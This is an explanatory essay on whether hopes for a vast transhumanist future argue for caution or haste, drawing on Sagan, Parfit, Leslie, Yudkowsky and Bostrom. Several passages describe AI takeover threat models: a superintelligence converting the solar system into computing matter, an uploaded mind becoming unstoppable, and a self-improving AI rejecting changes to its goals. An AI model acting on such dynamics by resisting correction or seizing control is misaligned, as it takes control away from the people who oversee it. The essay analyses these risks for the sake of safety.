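# Astronomical future value as a reason for caution rather than haste

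## What hope might do to caution, and the ideas needed to judge it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human health, lifespan and intellect. Transhumanists expect science to make possible vast numbers of long and excellent lives. Some of the technologies they rely on could also destroy humanity, so anyone who shares this hope has to decide how much danger to accept and how long to wait.

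Two people can fully share the hope of a wonderful future and still disagree about how quickly to pursue it. One wants to reach it as fast as possible, because every year of delay is a year without it and people keep dying in the meantime. The other would accept a long wait to make sure first that nobody loses it on the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued between 2001 and 2003 that the size of the possible future favours safety over speed. Many critics, by contrast, suspect that people who dream about a wonderful future stop looking at what could go wrong.

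### The transhumanist picture

Bill Joy was worried about the future, but his Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) gives a good outline of what his fellow technologists hoped for and expected. Joy was then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had told him that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robots. The engineer Eric Drexler had written *Engines of Creation*, a mid-1980s book about nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms), which he thought would make almost every product cheap and almost every disease curable.

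Bostrom (2003) focused on the settlement of space. In that future, people now alive might halt and reverse their own ageing, use the resources of other stars to enlarge their minds, and live for perhaps billions of subjective years. Transhumanists call beings with capacities so far beyond ours "posthuman", and some expect to become posthuman by running their minds on computers. Freethink's *Will "The Singularity" rescue us from death?* describes this as uploading one's consciousness into silicon, where it would last as long as there were machines to store it. The article argues that the whole aim is misguided because a life without death would lose its meaning. The dispute over haste and caution is among people who do want such a life, so a reader who agrees with the article will see nothing here to hurry towards or to protect.

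### The complacency claim and its two versions

The strongest version of the claim is that the better the future people expect from technology, the less danger they see on the way to it, and the less they do about the danger they do see. If so, the people most enthusiastic about a transhumanist future would be the worst judges of whether to risk it.

That sentence combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The estimate version is that hope makes people think a catastrophe is less likely than it is. The effort version is that hope makes people do less to prevent one, whatever they think of the odds. Both claims appear in Joy's essay.

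When Joy read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, he "felt sure he had to be understating the dangers", and in particular the probability of a bad outcome. This is the estimate version of the worry, in which hope leads someone to underestimate the danger, applied to one man. But Joy also reports that Kurzweil saw "a better than even chance of making it through" and said people had always accused him of optimism. Someone who thinks survival is only somewhat more likely than not still sees serious danger. Kurzweil may still have underestimated it, but Joy's unease doesn't establish that he did, or that hope was the reason.

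In *The Uses of Pessimism*, the philosopher Roger Scruton described one way hope might weaken caution, which he called the best case fallacy. People who must choose under uncertainty imagine the best outcome and assume that they need consider no other, as The London Magazine's review of the book, also titled *The Uses of Pessimism*, explains. Scruton even denied that gamblers take risks, because they play "in the full expectation of winning" (quoted in Didau, 2015, *The best case fallacy or, why we balls things up*). Oldsman, in *Optimism and false hope*, had expected Scruton to attack people who sit and wait for things to improve, but found that he feared reckless believers in quick fixes more. Scruton's large-scale example was the mortgage crisis of 2008, in which traders told themselves that borrowers would always keep paying for the homes they lived in, and nobody checked what would happen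 if things went badly. The fallacy explains only part of that crisis. By Scruton's own account many factors contributed, including a law that pressed banks to lend to poorer households, and lending under official pressure is not the same as lending out of excessive hope.

Joy's evidence for the effort version was his own experience. Drexler's book gave him "a sense of calm" when he read it in the 1980s. Incredible progress seemed possible and perhaps inevitable, and he expected the utopia to arrive in due time. He therefore felt less pressed to solve present problems and saw no sense in staying up all night to work. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

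This is the best first-person testimony for the complacency claim in that literature, but its details fit the claim less well than they first seem to. Drexler, who had the vision first and presumably felt it most, wrote the warnings that Joy forgot, and he founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to help society prepare for nanotechnology. Joy told a conference in 1989 that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. He dropped the subject soon afterwards because physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or not any time soon. Then in the summer of 1999 a colleague told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical, and his alarm returned. His worry therefore rose and fell with his belief in the technology, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the complacency claim were true.

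Later writers apply the effort version to society as a whole. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) describes a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever we can picture technology doing is nearly within reach. For example, a device that removed carbon dioxide from the air at the flick of a switch would let us carry on living as we do. Imagining such a device is pleasant and requires nothing of anyone, and meanwhile people give less thought to measures that need sacrifice or trust in others, such as eating less meat. A post on the London School of Economics blogs blames an over-optimistic ideology for the public's "disarming apathy" about climate change and the loss of species, and raises the question of whether we would behave this way if a large asteroid were approaching.

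Suspicion of utopias is older than these arguments. The philosopher Hans Jonas, with the horrors of the Second World War in mind, wanted to separate responsibility from utopian thinking. *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism* (Suárez Muller, 2023) explains that he proposed a "heuristics of fear" instead, which calls for caution about both wild new technologies and new utopias. Suárez Muller himself wants to rescue a more realistic utopianism. Albert Camus distrusted hope in any great idea, religious or secular, that distracted people from reality. According to The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025), he thought pessimism could be the stronger force against inertia, and the philosopher Mara van der Lugt reads him as calling for action without any confidence of victory.

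The psychologist Steven Pinker has the opposite worry, that people who think humanity is doomed anyway will see no reason to give up a convenience to reduce the risk. He and the critics of hope may both be right, because effort looks equally pointless to someone sure of success and to someone sure of failure. Both worries are about certainty, which is only one of the things people mean by hope.

### What "hope" can mean

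A woman is going blind, and her doctors offer her an operation. The value of success is how good it would be for her to see again. Her confidence in success is how likely she thinks the operation is to work. Her impatience is how much she minds having it next year rather than this year. In ordinary speech people call all three hope, but they can vary independently. For example, she may long to see but expect to stay blind, or she may be sure the operation will work and still be happy to wait for a better surgeon.

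Transhumanists differ in the same way. Kurzweil set an enormous value on success and had modest confidence in it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* calls a transhumanist, puts the chance that humanity destroys itself in the next hundred years at about one in six. By contrast, Agar and Whatley (2024) quote David Sinclair, a Harvard researcher on ageing, as insisting that it is "actually going to be easy to cure aging and cancer". A critic can attack that confidence without addressing whether a cure for ageing would be good. In the same column, which interest.co.nz republished, Agar and Whatley give a reason to distrust such confidence, which is that the less people know about a field such as biology or space travel, the more they believe others can achieve in it.

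Impatience needs separate treatment because it can produce haste without complacency. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asks why anyone would build an artificial intelligence that they thought had a 25 percent chance of wiping out their species. He suggests they may believe that somebody else will build it if they don't, or that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Smith is guessing at motives, but someone could have the second one. Neither version of the complacency claim fits such a person, who hurries without misjudging the danger because they expect to die before a slower, safer route succeeds.

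### Expected value, and what a larger prize does

Expected value helps show what each kind of hope does to caution. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the example of a cave that may or may not have a hungry lion in it. If you can't tell, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding, even if it is in fact empty, and you should stay out when the expected harm of entering exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose shelter for the night is worth 10 units, meeting the lion would do 1,000 units of harm, and you estimate a 5 percent chance of a lion. The expected harm is 50 units, which exceeds the value of the shelter, so you should stay out.

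Now take someone who owns a prize and has a 10 percent chance of losing it. For a fixed price of 20 she can buy protection that removes the risk altogether. If the prize is worth 100, her expected loss is 10 and the protection is too dear. If the prize is worth 1,000, her expected loss is 100 and the protection is a bargain. Nothing has changed except how much she stands to lose. In general she should buy whenever

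(reduction in the chance of loss) × (value of the prize) > price of protection.

So a greater value of success, taken alone, justifies more caution. Hope can have the opposite effect only by changing another part of the calculation. Suppose that owning such a valuable prize makes her cheerful, and she lowers her estimate of the chance of loss from 10 percent to 1 percent. Her expected loss on the prize of 1,000 falls to 10, and she goes without protection. This is what the estimate version describes. The effect has to be fairly strong, though, because she keeps buying protection until her estimate drops below 2 percent. Slight optimism would still leave her better protected than the owner of the small prize.

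The effort version can work in two ways. She may still believe in the 10 percent but not get round to paying, even though her own figures imply that she should. Or she may think the protection unnecessary because she is sure somebody will invent a better lock in time. In that case she has lowered her estimate of how much her own effort would reduce the risk, and she is consistent, though perhaps badly mistaken. Joy's calm was of this second kind, as is trust in a future machine that cleans the air.

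### The price of waiting, and who pays it

The example involves a fixed price, but caution about a new technology often takes time rather than money. Economists call what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another an opportunity cost. A baker who opens her shop a month late so that an electrician can check the wiring may spend nothing on the delay, but she loses a month's takings. Bostrom applies the term to delays in settling space, where the loss is all the good lives that an earlier start would have made possible.

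When protection requires a delay, the size of the prize no longer determines whether it is worthwhile. Suppose the protection is free but takes a year to install, and waiting a year forfeits 2 percent of the prize. That is a loss of 2 from a prize of 100, or 20 from a prize of 1,000. The expected losses without protection are 10 and 100, so the wait is worth it in both cases. If the year forfeited 15 percent, it would be worth it in neither. The decision depends on what share of the prize the delay forfeits and how much risk it removes.

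The protection should guard against existential risks, which are those that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such a loss differs from a temporary disaster as a village eating the last of its seed corn differs from it losing one harvest to hail. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists extinction alongside other permanent losses: humanity might stagnate for good, reach the height of its technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it well and ruin things later. Bostrom chose the words "Earth-originating intelligent life" deliberately. For him, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, whereas permanently losing the chance to change might be one. His definition therefore includes some of the transhumanist hope, and a person content with human life as it is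 would count fewer outcomes as existential catastrophes.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. Bostrom's simple version assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or on whether the person already exists. If a couple could have a child and know that it would be happy, the child's happiness is a reason in favour, just as an equal gain to a living person would be. The total view is one form of what philosophers call an impersonal perspective, which counts all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choices.

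On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only in how they affect particular people. If a couple stay childless, they have deprived nobody of anything, so the happiness their child would have had is no loss. Philosophers differ on which people count. Bostrom's 2003 version counts people now alive and those who will in fact come to exist, while the timing models that matter most for the choice between speed and safety count only people now alive.

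The two views differ on how much waiting matters. Suppose a family can patch up its old house this year or spend ten years rebuilding it so that it stands for centuries. The grandmother may not live to move in. On the total view, her loss is a small part of a sum that includes everybody who will ever live there. If only people now alive count, most of that sum disappears and the ten-year wait matters far more, even though the family's views about how good the new house would be and how likely the old one is to fall down are the same.

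## 1983 to 2001: a vast future as a reason to survive and as a reason to hurry

Two arguments about a vast future existed before Bostrom combined them. People worried about nuclear war counted everyone who would never be born as part of the loss from human extinction. Some transhumanists measured the harm of waiting for a wonderful technology by the number of people who would die in the meantime.

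### Counting people who would never be born

By 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that dust and smoke from a nuclear war could leave the northern continents dark and frozen for months. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for such a war. A group of 40 biologists who assessed the new results would not exclude human extinction. Some people argued that this changed little, since the world's population was only about ten times the toll they already expected. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) answered that they were counting only those who would die in the war.

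For his own count, he assumed that the population would stay at a little under five billion, that people would live about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 successive lifetimes, and 100,000 times five billion is 500 trillion people. That is a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million.

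The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If humanity had only another 100,000 years, extinction would still prevent five trillion lives, 10,000 times the number killed in the smaller war. Under the original assumptions, even if a large war had only one chance in 10,000 of causing extinction, the expected loss would be 50 billion future lives, a hundred times the 500 million killed in the war itself. Sagan's climate model was crude, as he admitted, but his point about value requires only some real chance that a war would kill everyone.

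Sagan offered the figure of 500 trillion future people for readers who want to measure extinction in numbers. He wrote that extinction would also destroy culture and science and take away the significance of all the ancestors who had worked for their descendants, and he called it "the undoing of the human enterprise." Because of these other losses, a reader with a person-affecting view can refuse to count the 500 trillion and still think that the end of everything people have built would be worse than the deaths alone.

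The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument a year later in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), without estimating the number of future people. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

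If deaths are all that count, most people are right, because going from 99 to 100 percent adds only one death for every 99 that have already happened. But after the smaller war tens of millions of people are still alive, and their descendants could have the rest of the billion years for which Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable. Civilisation has lasted a few thousand years so far. If the whole possible history were one day, he wrote, we would have had a fraction of a second of it. (Five thousand years out of a billion works out at about 0.4 seconds.)

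The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If they never rebuilt, the war that kills 99 percent would destroy much of the future value that extinction would. Bostrom thinks one might expect civilisation to recover eventually even from complete collapse, so anyone who predicts permanent ruin has to explain what would prevent recovery. A permanent collapse would count as an existential catastrophe even if people were still alive.

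Parfit's argument requires only that Earth remain habitable. It doesn't depend on people settling other stars, living to 200 or moving into computers. Bostrom later estimated that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live normal lifespans, twenty times Sagan's total. Transhumanist hopes make the stakes larger, but a reader who finds them absurd still has reason to think extinction far worse than other disasters.

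Sagan and Parfit wrote more about what would be lost if humanity went extinct than about how likely extinction was. The philosopher John Leslie addressed both questions in *The End of the World* (1996), a book on human extinction. He surveyed dangers from war and disease to new technologies and high-energy physics experiments, and estimated the chance of extinction within the next five centuries at about 30 percent. He also argued against philosophers who hold that people would do nothing wrong by letting humanity die out.

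Leslie had another reason for pessimism, the doomsday argument, which he developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If another 500 trillion are on the way, as in Sagan's estimate, then everyone alive today is among the first 0.02 percent of all humans. That would be a surprising coincidence, whereas our position would be unsurprising if humanity ended soon. Leslie concluded that we should raise whatever estimate of the probability of early extinction we had reached on other grounds. He still thought effort was worthwhile, because people can reduce the dangers that the estimate is based on. Philosophers continue to dispute the argument, but if it is sound, the larger the future someone hopes for, the less confident they should be of getting it.

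### Counting deaths during the wait

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, announced his web essay "Staring Into the Singularity" on a transhumanist mailing list. The Singularity is the creation of minds smarter than humans, which he expected to transform the world in ways people could not predict. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he said the essay included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

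The case for this has two parts, the first of which is about how soon the Singularity could come. The essay's opening lines, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes, begin from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Human researchers do the work behind each doubling. Suppose computers as capable as humans take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one year, the following two years' worth in six months, and so on. The intervals add up as

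2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

On the mailing list Yudkowsky concluded that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after the machines match human researchers.

The other part explains why anyone should want this quickly. Minds far beyond ours could end ageing, disease and hunger. Yudkowsky put the world's death rate at 150,000 people a day and thought none of these deaths necessary. If the Singularity will stop them, bringing it forward by a day saves 150,000 people, and by a year about 55 million. He also saw much more to gain than an end to dying. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999) he called the Singularity the best hope for humanity because it offered the prospect of "endless growth for every human being".

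The economist Robin Hanson (1996), replying on the same list, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument that the power would keep doubling. He had already suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each generation of minds would take longer than the last to improve on itself. These are good objections to the four-year figure, but they do little to weaken the case for speed, because people would still die every day until the Singularity, even if it took longer to reach than Yudkowsky thought.

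What the argument leaves out is the chance that the technology itself destroys the prize. The full value of hurrying is

(lives saved by arriving sooner) − (added chance of catastrophe × everything the catastrophe would destroy),

and the case for speed contains only the first term. The second can be large even if nobody counts future people. About 5.8 billion people were alive in 1996. If rushing brought the Singularity forward by a year but added one percentage point to the chance that it killed everyone, the expected loss would be 58 million of them, slightly more than the 55 million saved.

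The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already raised the question of danger in *The Singularity* (1993), the article that did most to spread the idea. He predicted that the human era would end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence, and asked in the abstract whether events could be guided so that we survive. Yudkowsky also considered the danger, but he did not count it against the Singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he accepted that humanity might die in the transition and asked whether that would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He reasoned that humanity will certainly die within a billion years, so some generation will have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and he asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?"

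Parfit's book contains an answer to that question. A generation that gambles everything today risks losing the next billion years as well. The idea that humanity's death might be acceptable is harder to dismiss, since Bostrom's definition also leaves room for successors to *Homo sapiens*. But Yudkowsky assumed that whatever came next would be greater.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky had a different reason for haste. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as saying that without some kind of superhuman intelligence "*real soon*, we're dead meat". He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought 2020 the most realistic date for an artificial intelligence (AI) that could improve itself to superhuman levels. On those dates the war would come first, so speeding up AI was a way to survive. Den Otter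 proposed leaving Earth, perhaps for a colony on Mars. Yudkowsky replied that it was practically impossible for some people to survive the Singularity while others died in it, so humanity had to face it together. When someone proposed enhancing human brains first, he said that he couldn't rely on the world lasting that long, that he trusted humans even less than AIs, and that enhanced humans would build AIs anyway.

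This argument is stronger than the one from daily deaths because it compares risks. If waiting a year carries a 5 percent chance of a war that ends everything, and hurrying by a year adds only 2 percent to the chance of disaster from AI, a cautious person should hurry. But Yudkowsky estimated the danger of waiting and gave no comparable figure for the danger of reaching the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote around 2000, has the same gap. It defines failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so *prevents* the Singularity. War and billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. Strictly speaking, though, the plan would not have failed if an AI killed every human and survived, because the AI would itself be intelligent life in the solar system.

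Yudkowsky's early writing therefore only partly fits the complacency claim. He gave humanity a 30 percent chance, so he was hardly blind to danger in general, but he did not see the danger in the technology on which he had placed his hopes. He was not idle either. When a critic on the list said in 1996 that a posthuman future would take hard work, Yudkowsky answered that nobody should accuse him of "lying idle" and pointed to his guide to enhancing intelligence.

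### Why Yudkowsky put safe design first

In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky traced the error to his teenage belief that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, the missing term would be zero and there would be nothing to gain by going slowly. In 2000 he began to study how to give a machine good goals, at first as a precaution in case no objective morality existed for it to discover. The following year he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical proposal for designing a benevolent machine. He did not conclude until late 2002 that the problem was much harder and more dangerous than he had supposed.

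Yudkowsky puts design first because nobody may get a second attempt. He gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he can see that he would then commit murders. An AI that can rewrite itself likewise judges every proposed change by its current goals, so it will reject changes that would give it other goals. Yudkowsky writes on his website that such minds tend to keep the motives they started with, and that the goals of the first one able to improve itself may determine the future of Earth-originating intelligence. If its designers gave it bad goals, greater intelligence would make it better at pursuing them. A bad design could therefore lose that entire future, which is far more than a year's delay would lose.

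In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that his younger self did not know his plans were dangerous, and that his good intentions would have protected nobody. He thinks the only rule that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew that proceeding was safe. This rule is stricter than maximizing expected value, because if certainty is out of reach, it forbids ever going ahead, even when the remaining risk is tiny and another century of waiting would barely reduce it.

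Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts from 1996 to 1999 support his later account of what he believed then. The posts are a useful check because people who describe their own conversions tend to make the old self more foolish and the turning point sharper. Yudkowsky calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, including the 2001 design and the case for speed.

Yudkowsky kept this hope after he changed his mind. After his younger brother died in November 2004, he wrote about the death to three transhumanist mailing lists (Yudkowsky, 2004). On the web page that collects these messages, he calls death "a great evil" and says he would create a world where people lived forever if he could. So he still valued success as highly as before and still minded the daily deaths, but he had changed his estimate of the danger and his view of whether careful design could reduce it. The Singularity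 Institute, which he had helped to found in 2000, came to define its work by the same danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from machines that rapidly make themselves smarter. The book he published with Nate Soares in 2025 expresses a far stronger worry about that risk throughout.

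This case shows that a person can become much more cautious without giving up any hope, just by coming to believe that what he hopes for can be lost. One case cannot settle whether hope usually makes people careless.

### Putting a number on delay

In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), the astrophysicist Milan Cirkovic measured the harm of waiting by the lives that could exist elsewhere, rather than by deaths on Earth, as Yudkowsky had. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reports Cirkovic's estimate that each century of delay in settling our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses the potential for at least 10<sup>46</sup> human lives.

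Cirkovic based the estimate on the rate at which entropy increases. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. Water at the top of a waterfall can drive a mill, but once it reaches the bottom it no longer can. Similarly, most starlight strikes nothing, and nobody can use its energy again to run a body or a mind. Cirkovic divided an estimate of the usable energy the supercluster loses in a century by the amount one human life requires, which gives the number of lives that energy could have supported.

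Bostrom seriously doubted the result because it assumes that all of the lost entropy could have been put to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He considered this assumption radically incautious for a figure meant as a lower bound, so he opened his paper with Cirkovic's number but then calculated much smaller ones of his own.

If each century of delay loses 10<sup>46</sup> lives, each second loses about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. Even if that figure is a billion trillion times too high, one second of delay would lose more lives than Sagan thought were at stake in human extinction. On such figures, delay looks far worse than it did when Yudkowsky counted 150,000 deaths a day. Extinction also looks worse, because it would forfeit the lives of every later century as well as those of the next.

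## 2001 to 2003: why a vast future came to favour safety over speed

In April 2001, at a meeting of Drexler's Foresight Institute, Bostrom presented a paper on the ways humanity could lose its future. Leslie, Hanson and Cirkovic had commented on the paper, and Bostrom had discussed it with Joy. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

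Bostrom also considered whether people misjudge such dangers in a predictable direction. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, and 94 percent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These findings seem to support the estimate version of the complacency claim, but another study found that the public overestimated many common health risks. Bostrom warned that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to existential ones. He suspected a different bias, towards futures that would make a good story. Films show heroes defeating an army of robots far more often than they show humankind suddenly dying out, so sudden extinction feels far-fetched even if it is more probable. If he was right, people can underestimate the danger of extinction even when they aren't hoping for a particular outcome.

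### Disaster measured against posthuman potential

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Having a car stolen is a personal risk, and it is endurable because the owner can recover. A terminal risk either kills its victims or prevents them from ever living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom counts a lifetime in prison as terminal. Even in this individual case, the harm depends partly on the life the prisoner could otherwise have had. An existential risk is terminal for humankind as a whole.

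Bostrom described four ways humankind could lose a posthuman future. In one, a "bang", Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. For example, a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. In another, a "crunch", human life continues but people never become posthuman, perhaps because a world government uses mind-control technology to stop progress permanently.

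In a "shriek", people or their successors become posthuman but achieve only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might keep making itself smarter until nobody could resist it, then arrange the world to suit its preferences. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition between them could change a population much faster than biological evolution does. Minds that used some of their resources for play would lose ground to minds that used everything for productive work, and might eventually disappear.

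If humanity stayed on Earth with present lifespans and minds, and spent the next billion years in peace and comfort, most people would say that things had gone well. Bostrom's definitions classify this outcome as a crunch, and therefore an existential disaster. He concluded that without technology our chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil. That conclusion follows from how he defined the risks, not from new information about the dangers, so a reader who would be happy with such a future can reject it.

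Such a reader can still share most of Bostrom's worries, because he thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

By transhumanist standards, delay can also be a disaster. Many people now alive would like to become posthuman. If a posthuman world is desirable partly because they would get to live in it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for almost all of them, unless medicine had greatly extended their lives or they had been frozen and preserved. Bostrom accepted that such a transition would then count as a shriek. On that reading, the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky wanted to stop are already part of an existential disaster. Bostrom said this raised a deep question about value, which he would not try to resolve in that paper. The definition of existential risk therefore doesn't by itself favour safety over speed.

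Most of Bostrom's case for caution did not depend on how large the future might be. In the journal version, he gives four reasons why existential risks need special treatment. People cannot learn from trial and error when the first error is final. Institutions and instincts that developed around smaller disasters may not work for existential ones. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so markets will probably provide too little of it. Only the fourth reason mentions future generations. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits, and Bostrom did not estimate that factor until 2003.

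### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that banning the dangerous technologies would work. If a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild might be enough to wipe out humanity. He thought people had more influence over how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps over which one comes first.

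He therefore proposed "differential technological development": slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers can build the means of attack. Someone who follows this advice will want some inventions sooner and others later, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are for or against technological progress.

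Bostrom wanted superintelligence, among other technologies, to arrive early, even though it appears twice on his list of possible disasters. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once they had survived them, a superintelligence could advise on policy and help design defences against nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In 1999 Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence to come first, but Bostrom took the danger of superintelligence itself into account.

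The order in which nanotechnology and superintelligence arrive can affect the chance of surviving both. In an invented example, nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it comes first and a 4 percent chance if a superintelligence already exists to help, while superintelligence has a 15 percent chance either way. The chance of surviving both is then 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85) if nanotechnology comes first and 81.6 percent (0.85 × 0.96) if superintelligence does.

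But getting superintelligence first might require building it in a hurry. If haste raised its danger from 15 to 25 percent, the chance of surviving both would fall to 72 percent, and this order would be the more dangerous one. Getting superintelligence first is safer only if its danger stays below about 20 percent. Even if people must face a danger eventually, its size may depend on when they face it, and Bostrom's brief discussion does not address how much extra preparation might reduce it.

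Bostrom also thought caution could require force. He described a case in which a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, other laboratories will soon follow, and designs for a device that would destroy the biosphere are already on the internet. Most countries agree to strict controls, but one refuses. If persuasion and pressure failed, he thought a coalition should be ready to use force, though no more than necessary and only if there was a high probability of existential catastrophe otherwise. Even so, a government that overestimated the danger could start an unnecessary war, and war is one of the risks he listed.

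### The first statement of maxipok

The paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An outcome is okay if it contains no existential disaster. Suppose a foundation can either bring a cure for some disease forward by five years or reduce existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and the cure would have no effect on existential risk. Under maxipok, the foundation should choose the second project, however bad the disease is.

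Bostrom offered this as a guide to setting priorities, not as an absolute principle, because there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. Donors like to see who they have helped, but a catastrophe that has not happened yet has no victims for them to see. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, a more pessimistic rule under which people choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove every existential risk. For instance, a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment and destroy everything. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, so under maximin we should do whatever would be most enjoyable if extinction were about to happen. Maxipok gives people a reason to work on reducing existential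 risk because it takes into account the chance that they will succeed.

Bostrom (2003) gives the same ranking in *Transhumanist Values*, where he calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, because an extinct humanity will never explore posthuman life. He also wants everyone to have access to the new technologies. Because people die every day without it, he sees a reason to move as quickly as possible, other things being equal, which they are not if speed increases existential risk. He puts safety first but does not specify how much delay a given gain in safety would justify. Taken literally, a requirement to avoid catastrophe "at any cost" would justify waiting forever for a tiny gain.

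### How many lives each second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (2003) supplied the missing quantities. Bostrom, who distrusted Cirkovic's entropy-based estimate, started from the number of stars in our supercluster and asked how many people each could support. He first assumed that these people would be minds running on computers, as many transhumanists hope to be.

Bostrom took the supercluster to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. An advanced civilisation might surround each star with computers that ran on its energy and performed 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or less, and thought that simulating the brain's surroundings would not add much. The calculation is then

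10<sup>13</sup> stars × 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>55</sup> operations per second,

10<sup>55</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds running at the same time.

If a human life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century contains roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

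The figure for each star is the least secure of the three. Bostrom took it from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who designed these star-sized computers on paper. Bradbury told readers of an earlier version, *Matrioshka Brains* (1997), that the work had not been peer reviewed and that they should cite it "only if you can convince yourself of its accuracy". Even if his figure is a million times too high, each century of delay still loses 10<sup>32</sup> lives.

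A more basic doubt is whether a simulated brain would have any experiences. The entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, states the underlying assumption that what matters morally about a brain depends on how it functions rather than on what it is made of. If that is false, the 10<sup>38</sup> minds might have no moral value.

Bostrom therefore gave a second estimate that counts only biological humans. He supposed that about 10<sup>10</sup> of them could live around an average star, slightly more than the present population of the Earth. This gives 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time and a loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives per second of delay. He gave no source for the 10<sup>10</sup>, which depends as much on what people could build as on what stars provide. His two totals differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, but he thought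 the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that both are huge.

So far, the argument appears to favour settling space as quickly as possible. Even on the biological estimate, settling space one second sooner would add more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth. An engineer who made rockets slightly cheaper might do more good than all the doctors in history, provided that humanity went on to settle the stars.

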